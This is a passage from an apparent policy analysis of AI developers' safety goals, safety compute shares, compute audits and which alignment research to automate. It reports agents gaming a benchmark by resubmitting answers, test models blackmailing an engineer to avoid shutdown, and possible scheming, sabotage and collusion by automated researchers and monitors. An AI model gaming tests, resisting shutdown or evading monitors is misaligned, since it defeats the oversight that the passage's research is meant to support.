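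- **A test of success.** The company would say in advance what result would answer each question, and what it would do if the result didn't come. Anthropic did the first half of this for its jailbreak research, where its own system had to find at least as much as all the participants in its bug bounty combined. An equivalent for alignment might be to give auditors ten models, some with deliberately planted faults, and require them to find every fault without accusing a sound model. Measures of effort, such as the figures on researchers' time proposed in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, can show whether the company did the work but not whether the work succeeded. If the auditors failed, the clause would have to say whether the company would delay its next model, move more researchers to the problem, or go ahead and explain why.

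## Published safety goals and the share of research they receive

Of the documents developers have published, Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap comes closest to committing a share of research to safety goals. It sets dates for the goals, and often a test of success, but does not specify what share of research they will receive.

Anthropic says it publishes the goals partly because many of them need several departments to work together, and a public deadline makes that easier to arrange. It also hopes that other developers will copy the practice.

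First, the Roadmap may omit a subject because Anthropic expects to deal with it anyway, so it is not a ranking of safety problems by importance. In March 2026, for example, Anthropic finished a report on how long it should keep customers' data. In May, it was starting a major project on the subject but decided not to set a further goal, because it thought other internal processes would keep the project moving.

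### The goals Anthropic has closed

Anthropic has closed five goals since February. It keeps the old versions in an archive, *Previous goals*, along with its stated confidence in many of them.

| Goal | Target date | Stated confidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report on keeping customers' data | April 1, 2026 | High | Finished March 29; no further goal set |
| "Moonshot" security projects | April 1 to launch them; September 30 for results | High for the launch | Launched by April 2; results "broadly achieved" |
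| Roadmap for policymakers | July 1, 2026 | None stated | Counted as met by a framework published in June |
| Upholding Claude's constitution | October 1, 2026 | High for ordinary alignment assessments; moderate for interpretability and for checks on training data | Retired October 19 |
| Internal red-teaming | January 1, 2027 | Moderate | Completed October 6 |

The red-teaming goal has the clearest result. Anthropic built an automated system for finding jailbreaks and compared it with the people who had entered its bug bounties between April 20 and September 11. The comparison paired each of eight questions with each of three generations of classifiers. The system beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 pairs and matched it in the other. It needed 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks or months.

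Anthropic's result is impressive, though slightly narrower than its goal. The goal covered both chemical and biological weapons, but the bounties tested only the biological classifiers. Anthropic also aimed to match what all the participants could find together. Beating the best entry on every question is a reasonable reading of that aim, but a hundred people might find a greater variety of jailbreaks than one system.

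The two security projects were more exploratory. In one, staff built a prototype of Anthropic's main computing systems under extreme security, partly to learn how much the security would slow people down. In May, the company doubted that isolated networks would be practical within one or two years. By October, it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon, although it had put off the matching physical security in favour of other work.

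In the other project, staff built a way to check that a model's output came from a particular set of weights. This would reveal whether an attacker had secretly altered or replaced the model after training. The prototype runs on Anthropic's live systems, and the work has already caught one rare, harmless fault.

### The retired alignment goal

Only one goal, upholding Claude's constitution, dealt mainly with alignment. Anthropic promised to check a sample of its training data for serious conflicts with the constitution, to use interpretability in its alignment assessments, and to test its arguments about alignment thoroughly. It expected to test these arguments with "model organisms", models that researchers train to misbehave so that they can see whether an audit catches them.

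Anthropic did much of this. All its recent system cards include evidence from interpretability. But it tested its alignment arguments less extensively than it had intended, and it stopped the routine checks on training data because they found nothing that its existing reviews had missed. A later check also found nothing.

That could mean the training data is sound, or that the new check misses the same problems the old reviews did, especially since Anthropic had aimed only to find conflicts that Claude could detect. A company can tell which by planting some faulty examples and seeing whether the check finds them.

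On October 19, Anthropic retired the goal while it considers which goals would be most effective for alignment. It promised to publish more of its thinking, but its only current Roadmap promise on alignment is to keep the public constitution up to date. Three weeks later, it declared its research-acceleration threshold met. Its alignment research continues, and its policy still lists alignment assessments in the plan for automated research. But Anthropic has no dated public goal for finding out whether the AI taking over more of the research is trustworthy.

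### The goals still open

Five goals remain on Anthropic's latest list, which dates from October 19.

| Goal | Target date | What Anthropic has promised |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | December 15, 2026 | A proposal for how governments can support independent evaluators working inside companies, including their funding and access |
| Automated attack investigations | January 1, 2027 | A system that investigates misuse across many users with little or no human help, starting with cyberattacks |
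| "Eyes on everything" | January 1, 2027 | Central records of all critical AI development, which AI searches for threats |
| Pace of AI development | January 15, 2027 | A policy framework for dealing with the speed of progress, or an explanation of why there isn't one |
| "Leveling up across the board" | July 1, 2027 | A strong majority of the improvements on a long list of security measures |

The framework on pace fills a gap in the earlier policy roadmap. In its Advanced AI Framework of June 2026, Anthropic (2026) recommended rules for developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Those rules mostly concern deploying dangerous systems. Anthropic now thinks governments may also have to limit the speed of development, since automated research could advance faster than laws and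 safeguards. Amodei's proposed waiting period for new models would be one way to do this. Anthropic could also meet the goal by publishing an explanation instead of a proposal.

Two of the five goals are policy papers, and the other three concern security or monitoring. None is to study how models come to have bad aims or how researchers could detect them. "Eyes on everything" comes closest, because the AI that searches the records would look for worrying behaviour by other AI systems, but building such a system is a different task from finding out how much it misses.

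The schedule for the goals is also tight. Anthropic thought it plausible that AI would automate or dramatically speed up research as soon as early 2027, and it expected to have met most of its goals by then. When it declared the threshold met on November 10, it had finished the red-teaming, the security projects and the policy roadmap. It had not finished the attack investigations or central records, and the alignment goal was no longer among its goals. If the acceleration comes in early 2027, the two goals due on January 1 could be met just in time, but the broad improvement in security is due six months later.

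### How binding the goals are

The policy requires Anthropic to publish a Roadmap, but Anthropic can revise or drop the entries and decides whether it has met them. Mowshowitz objected in February that the entries were "public goals" and not commitments.

Anthropic says it will "strive to avoid" making a published safety goal less ambitious simply because it could not carry the goal out. This aim is the main restraint on changing the goals, and it still allows changes made because the company has learned something or found better uses for its staff.

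Outsiders can rarely tell these reasons apart, because a company with limited staff can describe almost any missed deadline as a choice to do something else first. On May 5, ten days before part of the secure-environment project was due, Anthropic moved the deadline to September 30 so that staff could work on its wider security improvements. This may well have been the right decision.

The retirement of the alignment goal is harder to judge. Anthropic says it retired the goal because it wants to find better ones, which fits the aim, but it admits in the same update that one part of the work had fallen short. A smaller change in July, which Anthropic called a clarification, also gave the company more time. It originally had to publish a new constitution within 90 days of a relevant internal update, but now the 90 days begin when it deploys a model trained on the new version.

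Anthropic keeps a dated public record of such changes, so readers can compare the current list of goals with the one from May, which still included the alignment goal. A company that kept its goals private could drop one without anyone outside noticing. A simple improvement would be to have an outsider grade each goal when Anthropic closes it, and to report a partial failure as a failure even if the company has good reasons for moving on.

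### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind have instead

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different way to connect research with permission to proceed. According to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), each company would adopt limits based partly on pretraining loss and would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone.

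Pretraining loss, often expressed as perplexity, measures how badly a model predicts text before developers train it to be a useful assistant. A model with a perplexity of 4 is about as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing between four equally likely next words. More capable models have lower perplexity, so a limit would set a minimum perplexity.

Such a milestone would give a company a strong reason to do the research needed to lift the limit, much as Anthropic's promise to pause once did. It would also direct that research towards understanding and monitoring models, rather than safety in general. But Pachocki left open what the milestone for continuing would be, although the proposal has an exact measure of when to stop.

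Even the exact measure has problems. Pachocki pointed out that companies' figures are hard to compare and that the limit would not cover progress made after pretraining. Reinforcement learning, for example, can make a model much better at writing code without changing its pretraining loss. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, add that a company could game the limit, for example by building a very capable model that never used the letter Z and so scored badly on ordinary text. They still think such a limit would be useful alongside other measures.

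Google DeepMind's nearest equivalent to Anthropic's Roadmap is a research agenda, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by Rohin Shah and colleagues. It describes the company's approach to misuse and misalignment, including helping people supervise AI that outperforms them and monitoring models in case training has failed to make them safe. The agenda covers more alignment questions than the Roadmap, and in much more detail, but it doesn't give readers a schedule for checking the company's progress.

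### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment and pledged it 20% of the compute the company had secured by then. The team, led by chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and alignment researcher Jan Leike, had four years to solve the main technical problems of aligning AI much smarter than people. It planned to start by building an automated alignment researcher.

The pledge was much smaller than it sounded because it covered only the compute OpenAI had secured by then. If the company's compute had tripled every year, it would have used 40 times its first-year compute over four years (1 + 3 + 9 + 27). A fifth of the first-year compute in each of those years comes to 0.8 times that amount, or 2% of the total.

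The team did not receive even that, Fortune reported in May 2024. About half a dozen people who knew the team's work told the magazine that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips and that its budget never came close to 20%. Sutskever and Leike left that month, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute.

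OpenAI's pledge set a goal, a deadline and a 20% share of compute, and it named the team's leaders. Outsiders could not check whether OpenAI was keeping the pledge, because the company had not published how it would count the 20% or when the team would get it. The public learned of the shortfall only after those leaders had left.

### What Anthropic measured in 2026

On September 17, 2026, Anthropic published some of the figures that had been missing in OpenAI's case. It measured how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people can oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its compute.

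The company estimated that in a single week, July 13–20, about 6% of the compute it used for AI research went to safety and about 12% to AI-driven research, EconoTimes reported. These are shares of research compute, not of all the company's compute, and they may overlap because AI can do safety research too.

Anthropic also estimated that Claude led about 26% of its research work in August. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) distinguishes AI that collaborates with people from AI that leads, meaning that it makes more of the important decisions, such as where to take the research next. The 26% is a share of research work and the 12% is a share of compute, so the two figures do not show that Claude's role doubled between July and August.

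Anthropic cautions that safety research often needs less compute than capabilities research. Safety's share of compute could therefore be much smaller than its share of researchers. If 40 of a company's 200 researchers worked on safety, and each used a quarter as much compute as a colleague in capabilities, safety would have 20% of the researchers but use just under 6% of the compute.

This explanation will become less convincing as AI takes over the research, because AI systems use a good deal of compute to read and think, while human researchers use almost none. An automated safety researcher needs roughly as much compute to think as an automated capabilities researcher, even if its experiments are smaller. If safety's share stays near 6% while AI does most of the research, it will be much harder to argue that safety is getting a large share of the labour.

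A figure from a single week can also mislead. If safety uses 6 of 100 units of compute and the company stops a training run that uses 40, safety's share rises to 10% without any extra safety work. Publishing figures regularly would solve this. Anthropic expects its own figures to change if companies agree to slow down. It has discussed reserving some compute for safety and limiting how much compute AI research agents can use, but has not committed to a figure for either.

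### Limiting the compute for capabilities research

Lifland (2026), an outside researcher, proposes in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that companies commit to regularly reporting how they divide their compute and having auditors check the reports. He argues that nearly any attempt to slow AI down needs such reports, even one that doesn't mention compute. For example, nobody outside Anthropic can confirm that a new model is doing no capabilities research during the company's 14-day wait unless they can see what all the company's chips are doing.

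*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes using the reports as the basis for a limit, under which companies would move compute from capabilities research to other uses.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer use that later feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer use | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that screen for misuse | 4% | 11% |
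| Research that does not advance capabilities | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The first two rows together fall from 66% to 20%. Before the change, research that does not advance capabilities accounts for 4 of the 68 percentage points that go to research, or about 6%, which is also Anthropic's estimate for safety in July. After the change, it accounts for 11 of 30, or about 37%.

Greenblatt's formula gives a rough estimate of how much this would slow progress. If compute for capabilities falls to 30% of its old level and researchers' labour stays the same, algorithmic progress runs at about 58% of its old pace. But AI labour also runs on that compute, and if labour falls by as much as compute does, progress slows to 30% of its old pace. Dean and Larsen estimate that a stricter cap of 15%, starting in January 2027, would delay the point at which AI improves itself explosively by about a year.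 They doubt a year would be enough to prevent AI from taking over, and they want governments to use the time to agree on something more lasting.

Of the 46 points of compute taken from capabilities, 32 go to customers, 7 to classifiers and 7 to other research. The customers' share makes the cap easier for companies to accept, because they can sell the compute they no longer use for research. It also means that a cap on capabilities does not by itself give much compute to safety. An earlier proposal, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, included the option of making companies spend all their compute on running models during a temporary pause, which would leave little for safety research that requires training models.

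### How an audit would work

Under Dean and Larsen's scheme, a company would log every job on its chips, recording the user, the type of chip, the time, the data or code involved, and any AI agent that started the job. The company would convert its use of different chips into a common unit, then use AI and human reviewers to classify each job. It might publish the results every two weeks, with an estimate of the error, and an outside auditor would check them.

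The report would also describe perhaps 30 projects that the company had labelled as non-capabilities work, chosen at random in proportion to their compute. If 10% of that compute was mislabelled, the sample would have about a 96% chance of including at least one mislabelled project. If only 2% was, the chance would be about 45%. Readers would still have to recognise the mislabelled project from its description, so this check is best at catching large-scale cheating.

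Dean and Larsen accept that their basic method would not withstand determined cheating. With further measures, they think auditors could keep the error to about 6%, even under strong pressure. If this means 6% of all compute, the error is small compared with a cut in capabilities from 66% to 20%, but larger than the 4% that other research receives in the first column of their example. An auditor could therefore confirm a company's slowdown much more easily than an increase of a few points in its safety research.

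### What counts as capabilities work

A limit also requires a definition of capabilities work. Dean and Larsen count compute as capabilities work if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even if it also improves safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want a definition that would slow progress if companies obeyed it, that experts could apply consistently, and that would remain effective even if companies relabelled their work. They would rather count some harmless work as capabilities than miss work that speeds up progress, and they are willing to ignore activities that use very little compute.

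Dean and Larsen's wording suggests answers like these in some difficult cases:

| Activity | Probable classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Searching a finished model for hidden goals | Not capabilities | The search finds faults without making the model more able |
| Training a small model to deceive, to test an audit | Not capabilities | The model is of little use for anything else |
| Training a model to follow instructions more faithfully | Capabilities | The model becomes more useful as well as safer |
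| Building tests that also show which training methods work best | Capabilities | The results help developers train stronger models |
| Training an AI to be better at safety research | Capabilities | Most of the same skills help with ordinary AI research |

The last case matters most for automated research. A company that wanted AI to do its safety work would have to use its capabilities allowance to train the AI for it. Counting this training as capabilities work is defensible, because an automated safety researcher could quickly be put to work on capabilities instead. But under a tight cap, the training would have to compete with everything else that makes models more commercially valuable, so the cap could reduce some of the safety research it was meant to protect.

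The definition has to depend on what the work does, because a company can relabel its projects. Suppose a company calls reinforcement learning on programming tasks "robustness research". A memo from the project's leader might be enough to satisfy a rule based on the work's purpose. If the rule instead depends on whether the results would help build a more capable model, an auditor can see from the code and data that they would. The company might then move the project to another firm's chips, which is why Dean and Larsen also worry about compute outside the company's own records.

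Some mistakes would be honest, since a definition can only cover effects that people can foresee, and even researchers don't always know what their work will lead to. For example, training models on human feedback began partly as safety research and became one of the main ways of turning them into useful products.

The rule to ignore work that uses little compute is practical because auditors can't examine every small experiment, but it would miss a small experiment that led to a much better training method. It would also miss much safety research, if Anthropic is right that such research often needs little compute.

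Westover and Sheffield note that the simplest definition of capabilities work would include everything an AI company does. They prefer a more complicated definition, partly so that companies can use their remaining compute for safety. If auditors found this definition too hard to apply, Westover and Sheffield suggest dropping the exemption for narrow safety work, the one for narrow product development, or both. Dropping the safety exemption would make cheating harder, but it would also put safety research under the same cap as the capabilities work it was supposed to catch up with.

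### The same share spent on different questions

Suppose two companies each give 20% of their research compute to safety, and auditors confirm both figures. One uses nearly all of it for classifiers that stop people from getting help with biological weapons. The other uses it to find out whether an AI system that does research is sabotaging its successors. Both would report the same number, but only the second company would be learning whether it could safely let AI run its research.

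The first company might even have the better record on its published goals. Jailbreak research suits a public target because a company can test its defenses against the people who enter a bug bounty. Nobody has a list of all the hidden goals a model might have to test against, so a company that wants to be seen meeting its targets will tend to choose other research for them. Anthropic completed its red-teaming goal early and withdrew its alignment goal to reconsider it, which fits this pattern, though two cases can't establish it.

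Companies could make the figures more useful by reporting compute for each safety question, as well as the total. Dean and Larsen's random sample of projects would already give outsiders some of this information. A company could go further and list how much compute it used for, say, filtering misuse, testing its monitors and detecting deception. Anthropic could start by breaking down the 6% it has already measured. Critics could then ask why one question received ten times as much compute as another.

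## Which safety research to give to automated researchers

The usual advice is to start automated researchers on safety questions whose answers people can check. AI can produce results on almost any subject, but the results are of little use if nobody can tell which are good.

### Two feedback loops

Carlsmith hopes that his second feedback loop, in which AI helps make the next generation safe, can keep pace with the first, recursive self-improvement. The second loop needs a starting point, which he calls an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product). He takes the term from Jan Leike and uses it to mean AI that can safely do all the intellectual work of alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Carlsmith argues that building it can't be harder than aligning a superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, because an aligned superintelligence would qualify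 and weaker systems probably would too. People could still fail to build an alignment MVP, though, or build it too late.

### Checking by experiment, by proof or by argument

Carlsmith divides research by how people can check it. They can check some of it by experiment, such as a claim that a training method makes a model less deceptive, and some by formal proof, where a mathematician or a computer program verifies each step. He calls the rest conceptual research, which people can judge only by thinking and arguing about it. It includes deciding which threats matter, working out what it means for an AI system to have a goal, and designing an overall safety strategy.

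Physicists and biologists have made much progress that experts agree on, while philosophers and forecasters of the distant future still disagree about basic questions. Alignment researchers even disagree about which existing alignment research is good, so a company that wanted AI to match the best human work would first have to decide which work is best.

Carlsmith therefore expects companies to automate experimental work more safely than conceptual work. If they can grade the results, they can train AI on the grades and correct its mistakes. The experimental work would then help with the conceptual work. For example, automated researchers could have two AI systems debate thousands of questions in front of people who don't know the answers, and measure how often those people reach the right one. A method that worked well could help people judge conceptual research, where there are no known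 answers to check against.

He is cautiously optimistic that people can build an alignment MVP without major conceptual advances that experiments can't test. But he accepts that the safety case would be partly conceptual, because somebody has to combine many kinds of evidence into one judgement about risk. This is awkward for responsible scaling policies, because the safety case they call for is among the work people would be least able to check if AI did it.

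The plan could fail in several other ways. An automated researcher might cheat on its tests, tell people what they want to hear, or produce work that nobody knows how to judge. A scheming one might sabotage the research or hold back its best ideas. There may be too few examples of good alignment research to train on, since the field is young. A company might also build an alignment MVP but leave it too little time or compute to be useful. Carlsmith considers these practical failures extremely serious and has no clever solution beyond doing the work and making time for it.

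If the available AI might be scheming, he would first look for another plan. If he found none, he would use the AI only for research that people can check very thoroughly, and only until that research had shown them how to rule out scheming.

### Automating a procedure and automating research

In *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*, Hobbhahn makes a more practical distinction between pipeline automation, where AI carries out a procedure that people have designed, and research automation, where AI also comes up with the ideas. When he wrote the post, he thought AI could already do a good deal of pipeline automation but probably not research automation.

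| Field | Pipeline automation | Research automation |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | Build and improve large numbers of realistic test environments | Study how to design better tests and draw out a model's abilities |
| Red-teaming | Run thousands of attacks on a model at once | Compare strategies and invent new kinds of attack |
| Monitoring | Train a monitor against a model that tries to evade it | Experiment with prompts, training data and combinations of monitors |
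| Interpretability | Label parts of a model by the text that activates them | Improve existing methods and, much later, find new ones |

He expected monitoring to benefit early from research automation, because many small improvements to monitoring depend more on good execution than on new ideas. Developing an entirely new approach to interpretability would be much harder to automate, partly because people have struggled for years to agree on how to judge one.

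A pipeline is most useful if a company builds it before the model that will run it is ready. In Hobbhahn's example, a company wants to use each new model to monitor other models. It prepares tests of whether the new model is hiding its abilities, would collude with a model it was supposed to watch, or is seriously misaligned. When the model arrives, staff run the tests and, if it passes, start using it as a monitor. This preparation would make Anthropic's 14-day wait more valuable, because a company that began building its tests on the first day could easily spend the whole wait on them.

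Hobbhahn also thinks the order matters. For example, researchers should learn to measure and reduce a model's awareness of being tested before they rely on other alignment tests. More generally, he would first automate work on the earliest assumptions in a safety argument, because the later ones depend on them. Improvements to physical security should also start early, since more AI labour won't speed up construction much.

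A problem also suits automated researchers better if it splits into many projects that agents can work on separately, rather than having one central difficulty that somebody must solve first. Short tasks help too, because AI can do them sooner. A problem can have either property without the other. For example, a company could have 1,000 agents each build a test environment, even if each environment took weeks.

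The choice also depends on how easily researchers can mistake activity for progress. An interpretability method that explains half of what happens inside a model might look impressive, but a hidden goal could lie in the other half. Another consideration is how directly the research leads to aligning much more capable AI.

AI companies will control most of the AI labour, so outsiders proposing research have to consider whether those companies would recognise it as worthwhile. For a company, though, that recognition is a poor reason to choose one question over another. If a company published its reasons, it would be easier to see when it had chosen a question because it was familiar.

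### What AI agents achieved in 2026

In 2026, Anthropic published two experiments that tested automated alignment research directly. In April, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) gave nine agents a problem that resembles people supervising AI smarter than themselves. A weak model labels the training examples, often wrongly, and the agents have to train a stronger model without seeing the correct labels. The score is the fraction of the gap they close between the weak model's accuracy and the accuracy the strong model would reach if trained on correct labels. If those are 60% and 80%, a method that reaches 70% scores 0.5.

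In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had teams of five agents reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks (*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*). The agents read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it for about 30 minutes on one chip, and used the scores to choose what to try next.

| | Wen and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
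|---|---|---|
| Agents | Nine, running Claude Opus 4.6 | Five for each kind of failure, running Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Human baseline | Two researchers tuned four earlier methods for seven days and scored 0.23 | 28 researchers proposed methods for seven of the ten failures, with up to eight hours each |
| Result | 0.97 after five days | The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven |
| Cost | About $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour | About $4 per agent-hour to run the AI, not counting training |
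| Outside the original test | Mixed results on new subjects; no clear gain in training a production model | Improvement on a hidden benchmark for all ten failures, and on larger models |

The April score of 0.97 overstates what the agents achieved, because they could submit answers as often as they liked and keep whatever scored well. They also cheated in ways the researchers hadn't predicted. Some changed the answer to one question and resubmitted, to see from the score which answer was right. A better test is whether the methods worked elsewhere. The best one also worked on mathematics and programming, while a second worked on mathematics but failed on programming. When the team tried one of the top methods in Anthropic's own training system, with Claude Sonnet 4, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance, though they suspected their own implementation was at fault.

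Chen and colleagues guarded against this by having the agents improve several benchmarks at once and hiding another from them. The gains carried over to the hidden benchmark and to models up to 4.7 times as large. In open-ended audits, where another AI system invented new situations, the trained models behaved better in almost every comparison.

The comparison with people is less fair because the human researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the winning AI method was the best of about 150. The total costs were closer than the hourly rates. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, and one researcher at $150 an hour would cost $1,200 for eight hours. But the agents would produce a long list of tested methods rather than the researcher's one untested idea.

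The fixes also had a drawback that the main result doesn't show. The check on general ability could miss a drop of roughly 11 points or more. The reported models' scores on an instruction-following test fell for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Each drop was within the margin of error, but drops in all ten cases are unlikely to be due to chance.

In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released model. Of all the trials, this one is closest to what developers hope to do, which is to have each model help align a better one. It provides weaker evidence about generalisation than the trials on small models, because the agent was working to improve its score on the same kind of audit used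 for the final score.

These experiments partly answer Hobbhahn's doubts about research automation, because the agents thought of the methods themselves. They could do so because people had already built good tests. The title of another version of the August paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), describes the result more precisely. Chen and colleagues warn that agents have nothing to improve when a failure has no benchmark, and that failures that appear only after days of work would take much longer to study.

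People may therefore be most useful in deciding what to measure. Starting the August agents from a researcher's idea did not improve their results. But *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) found that people still played a pivotal role when agents created benchmarks, especially in coming up with ideas. Wen and colleagues similarly wrote in April that the bottleneck was moving from proposing and running experiments to designing evaluations. If they are right, a company with plentiful AI labour should move its human researchers towards designing tests before it assigns them more agents.

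### When a fix works only on the test

A good score can make a problem look solved when it isn't. Anthropic learned this from a test that placed its models in fictional dilemmas, where they sometimes did things like blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company tried to stop this behavior.

The company first trained a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI system behaving well in dilemmas like those in the test. Bad behaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the reasons for behaving well, it fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much data, to about 1%. But this training did not reduce misalignment in separate audits. In one respect the company was worse off, because it could no longer use the test to detect the remaining problem.

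Examples in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice worked better. Three million tokens of this material improved the test score as much as about 85 million tokens of the earlier kind, and the model also did better on a broader audit. The team thinks the examples worked because they taught the model ethical reasoning as well as the right answers.

An automated researcher told only to lower the blackmail rate could easily have stopped at the first kind of data. Chen and colleagues saw the same danger in August, when agents that improved only one benchmark found methods that didn't generalise. A company that learns this should spend less effort on finding more ways to lower the same score, and more on new audits that played no part in the training and on research into why some training carries over to new situations. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and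 colleagues, 2026) offers one lead, reporting that two models given identical alignment training could adopt different values, depending on which documents about their intended behaviour they had been trained on beforehand.

Anthropic's interpretability team has since changed its priorities for related reasons. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The team used to work mainly towards a complete account of how models function, but now concentrates on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting bad intentions that a model doesn't write down and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. It also studies how models generalise.

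Another reason for the change is that models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Hobbhahn proposes switching to control in response, but Lindsey wants better ways to inspect models' internal workings.

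Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a similar shift towards practical problems in December 2025, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Two leading teams have now moved in the same direction, which makes the change more likely to be sensible but leaves fewer people working on the complete account.

### Ranking four projects

Suppose a company is deciding which of four projects should get its automated researchers first. It scores each project from 1 to 5 on how well people can check the results, how easily many agents can work on it at once, and how soon the company needs the results. The scores below are illustrative.

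| Project | Checkability | Parallelism | Urgency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated evaluations | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Interpretability of a known behaviour | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| A formal proof that one security component works | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| A theory of what counts as aligned | 1 | 1 | 4 |

Staff can check whether an evaluation catches a fault planted in a model, but it is harder to know whether the evaluation would catch one that arose naturally. Agents can build thousands of evaluations separately. The company needs new evaluations soon because models are becoming too capable for the old ones.

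Researchers can test an explanation of a known behaviour by altering the part of the model that supposedly causes it and seeing whether the behaviour stops. Even if it does, the explanation may be incomplete. This work is urgent if models are writing down less of their reasoning, but it may take a long time to produce useful results. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that current tools for examining a model's internals have given AI agents no clear advantage in this kind of work. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use one common family of these tools, appeared only in September.

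A computer can check every step of a formal proof, but the proof covers only the component and the kinds of attack that people specified, so ordinary security improvements would probably protect the company sooner. The theory scores lowest on checkability because people can judge it only by argument, and lowest on parallelism because later parts depend on a few central ideas. It is still fairly urgent because it could take a long time and later safety cases may rely on it.

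The order depends on the weights.

| Project | Equal weights | Mostly checkability (60%, 30%, 10%) | Mostly urgency (30%, 10%, 60%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated evaluations | 4.0 | 3.7 | 3.8 |
| Interpretability | 3.7 | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Security proof | 3.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| Theory | 2.0 | 1.3 | 2.8 |

Each set of weights puts a different project first. A company that doesn't yet trust its AI should give most weight to checkability and start with the proof. A company that expects dangerous models within months might give most weight to urgency and start with interpretability. Evaluations rank first or second under every set of weights, so they are a safe choice for a company that can't decide which weights to use.

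The theory comes last in every column, but two of the three criteria measure how well a project suits AI, not how much it matters. The low score is a reason to give the theory to people. Wen and colleagues hope that AI will take over well-specified problems and give researchers more time for vaguer, riskier ones. A company would get this benefit only if its researchers used the time that way. If it moved them to capabilities work, nobody would be working on the theory.

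### The case against handing safety research to AI

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute argue that this kind of plan could convince a company that a dangerous model is safe, even if the AI doing the research is not scheming. They are concerned about tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding what an experiment on a weak model implies about a much stronger one, or combining many pieces of evidence into an overall estimate of risk.

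People make mistakes on these tasks too, but Bowkis and colleagues think AI's mistakes will be harder to find. Training rewards AI for work that reviewers approve of, so the errors that remain tend to be those that reviewers miss. AI can also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, when writing a test for scheming, it might choose a file name that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. And it can produce so much research that people review it in a hurry.

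Automated researchers' mistakes may also be related, because many copies of one model share the same training. Suppose ten studies each have a 30% chance of missing that a model is scheming. If the studies are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about 6 in a million. A 5% chance that all ten miss it because they share a false assumption would raise that figure to at least 5%, more than 8,000 times as high. A safety case that treated the studies as independent would therefore greatly understate the risk, even if each study had stated its own uncertainty correctly.

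Bowkis and colleagues disagree with Carlsmith mainly about how far experiments can correct such errors. Carlsmith thinks much alignment research resembles ordinary science, where later results expose earlier mistakes. They reply that alignment lacks a safe way to learn from the final result, since a company might discover its error only after deploying a misaligned model. Experiments from 2026 give some support to both views. Wen and colleagues could measure their method's effect in production, so they learned that it brought no clear gain there. A company that wrongly concluded that a model wasn't scheming might have no comparable measurement to reveal the mistake.

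A reader of Hobbhahn's post raised a related objection. If companies automate experimental work very successfully but neglect theory, they may set off recursive self-improvement without a framework that would hold for superintelligence. Someone who accepts this would raise the theory's urgency in the example from 4 to 5. With most of the weight on urgency, the theory would then score 3.4 and overtake the security proof. But AI would still be poorly suited to the work, so the company would need more human researchers and more time. If nobody can make automated safety research trustworthy soon enough, no ordering of projects will make up for that, and the priority becomes slowing capabilities down. Carlsmith also wants companies to hold back capabilities, but he doesn't want to rely on a long pause alone.

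Bowkis and colleagues want research on whether AI can do the hard tasks reliably, but they don't conclude that companies should stop automating. Much of the research they propose can itself be checked. Researchers could give an agent the records of a finished project whose outcome it doesn't know, and see whether it reaches the right conclusion. One team could hide errors in a collection of papers while another team, helped by AI, tried to find them. A company that took the objection seriously would do this work before expanding its automated research, and would produce no more research than it could properly review.

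They also count deciding the direction of a body of research among the tasks that people find hard to supervise. If a company let its automated researchers set their own priorities, it would be giving them one of the decisions it was least able to check.
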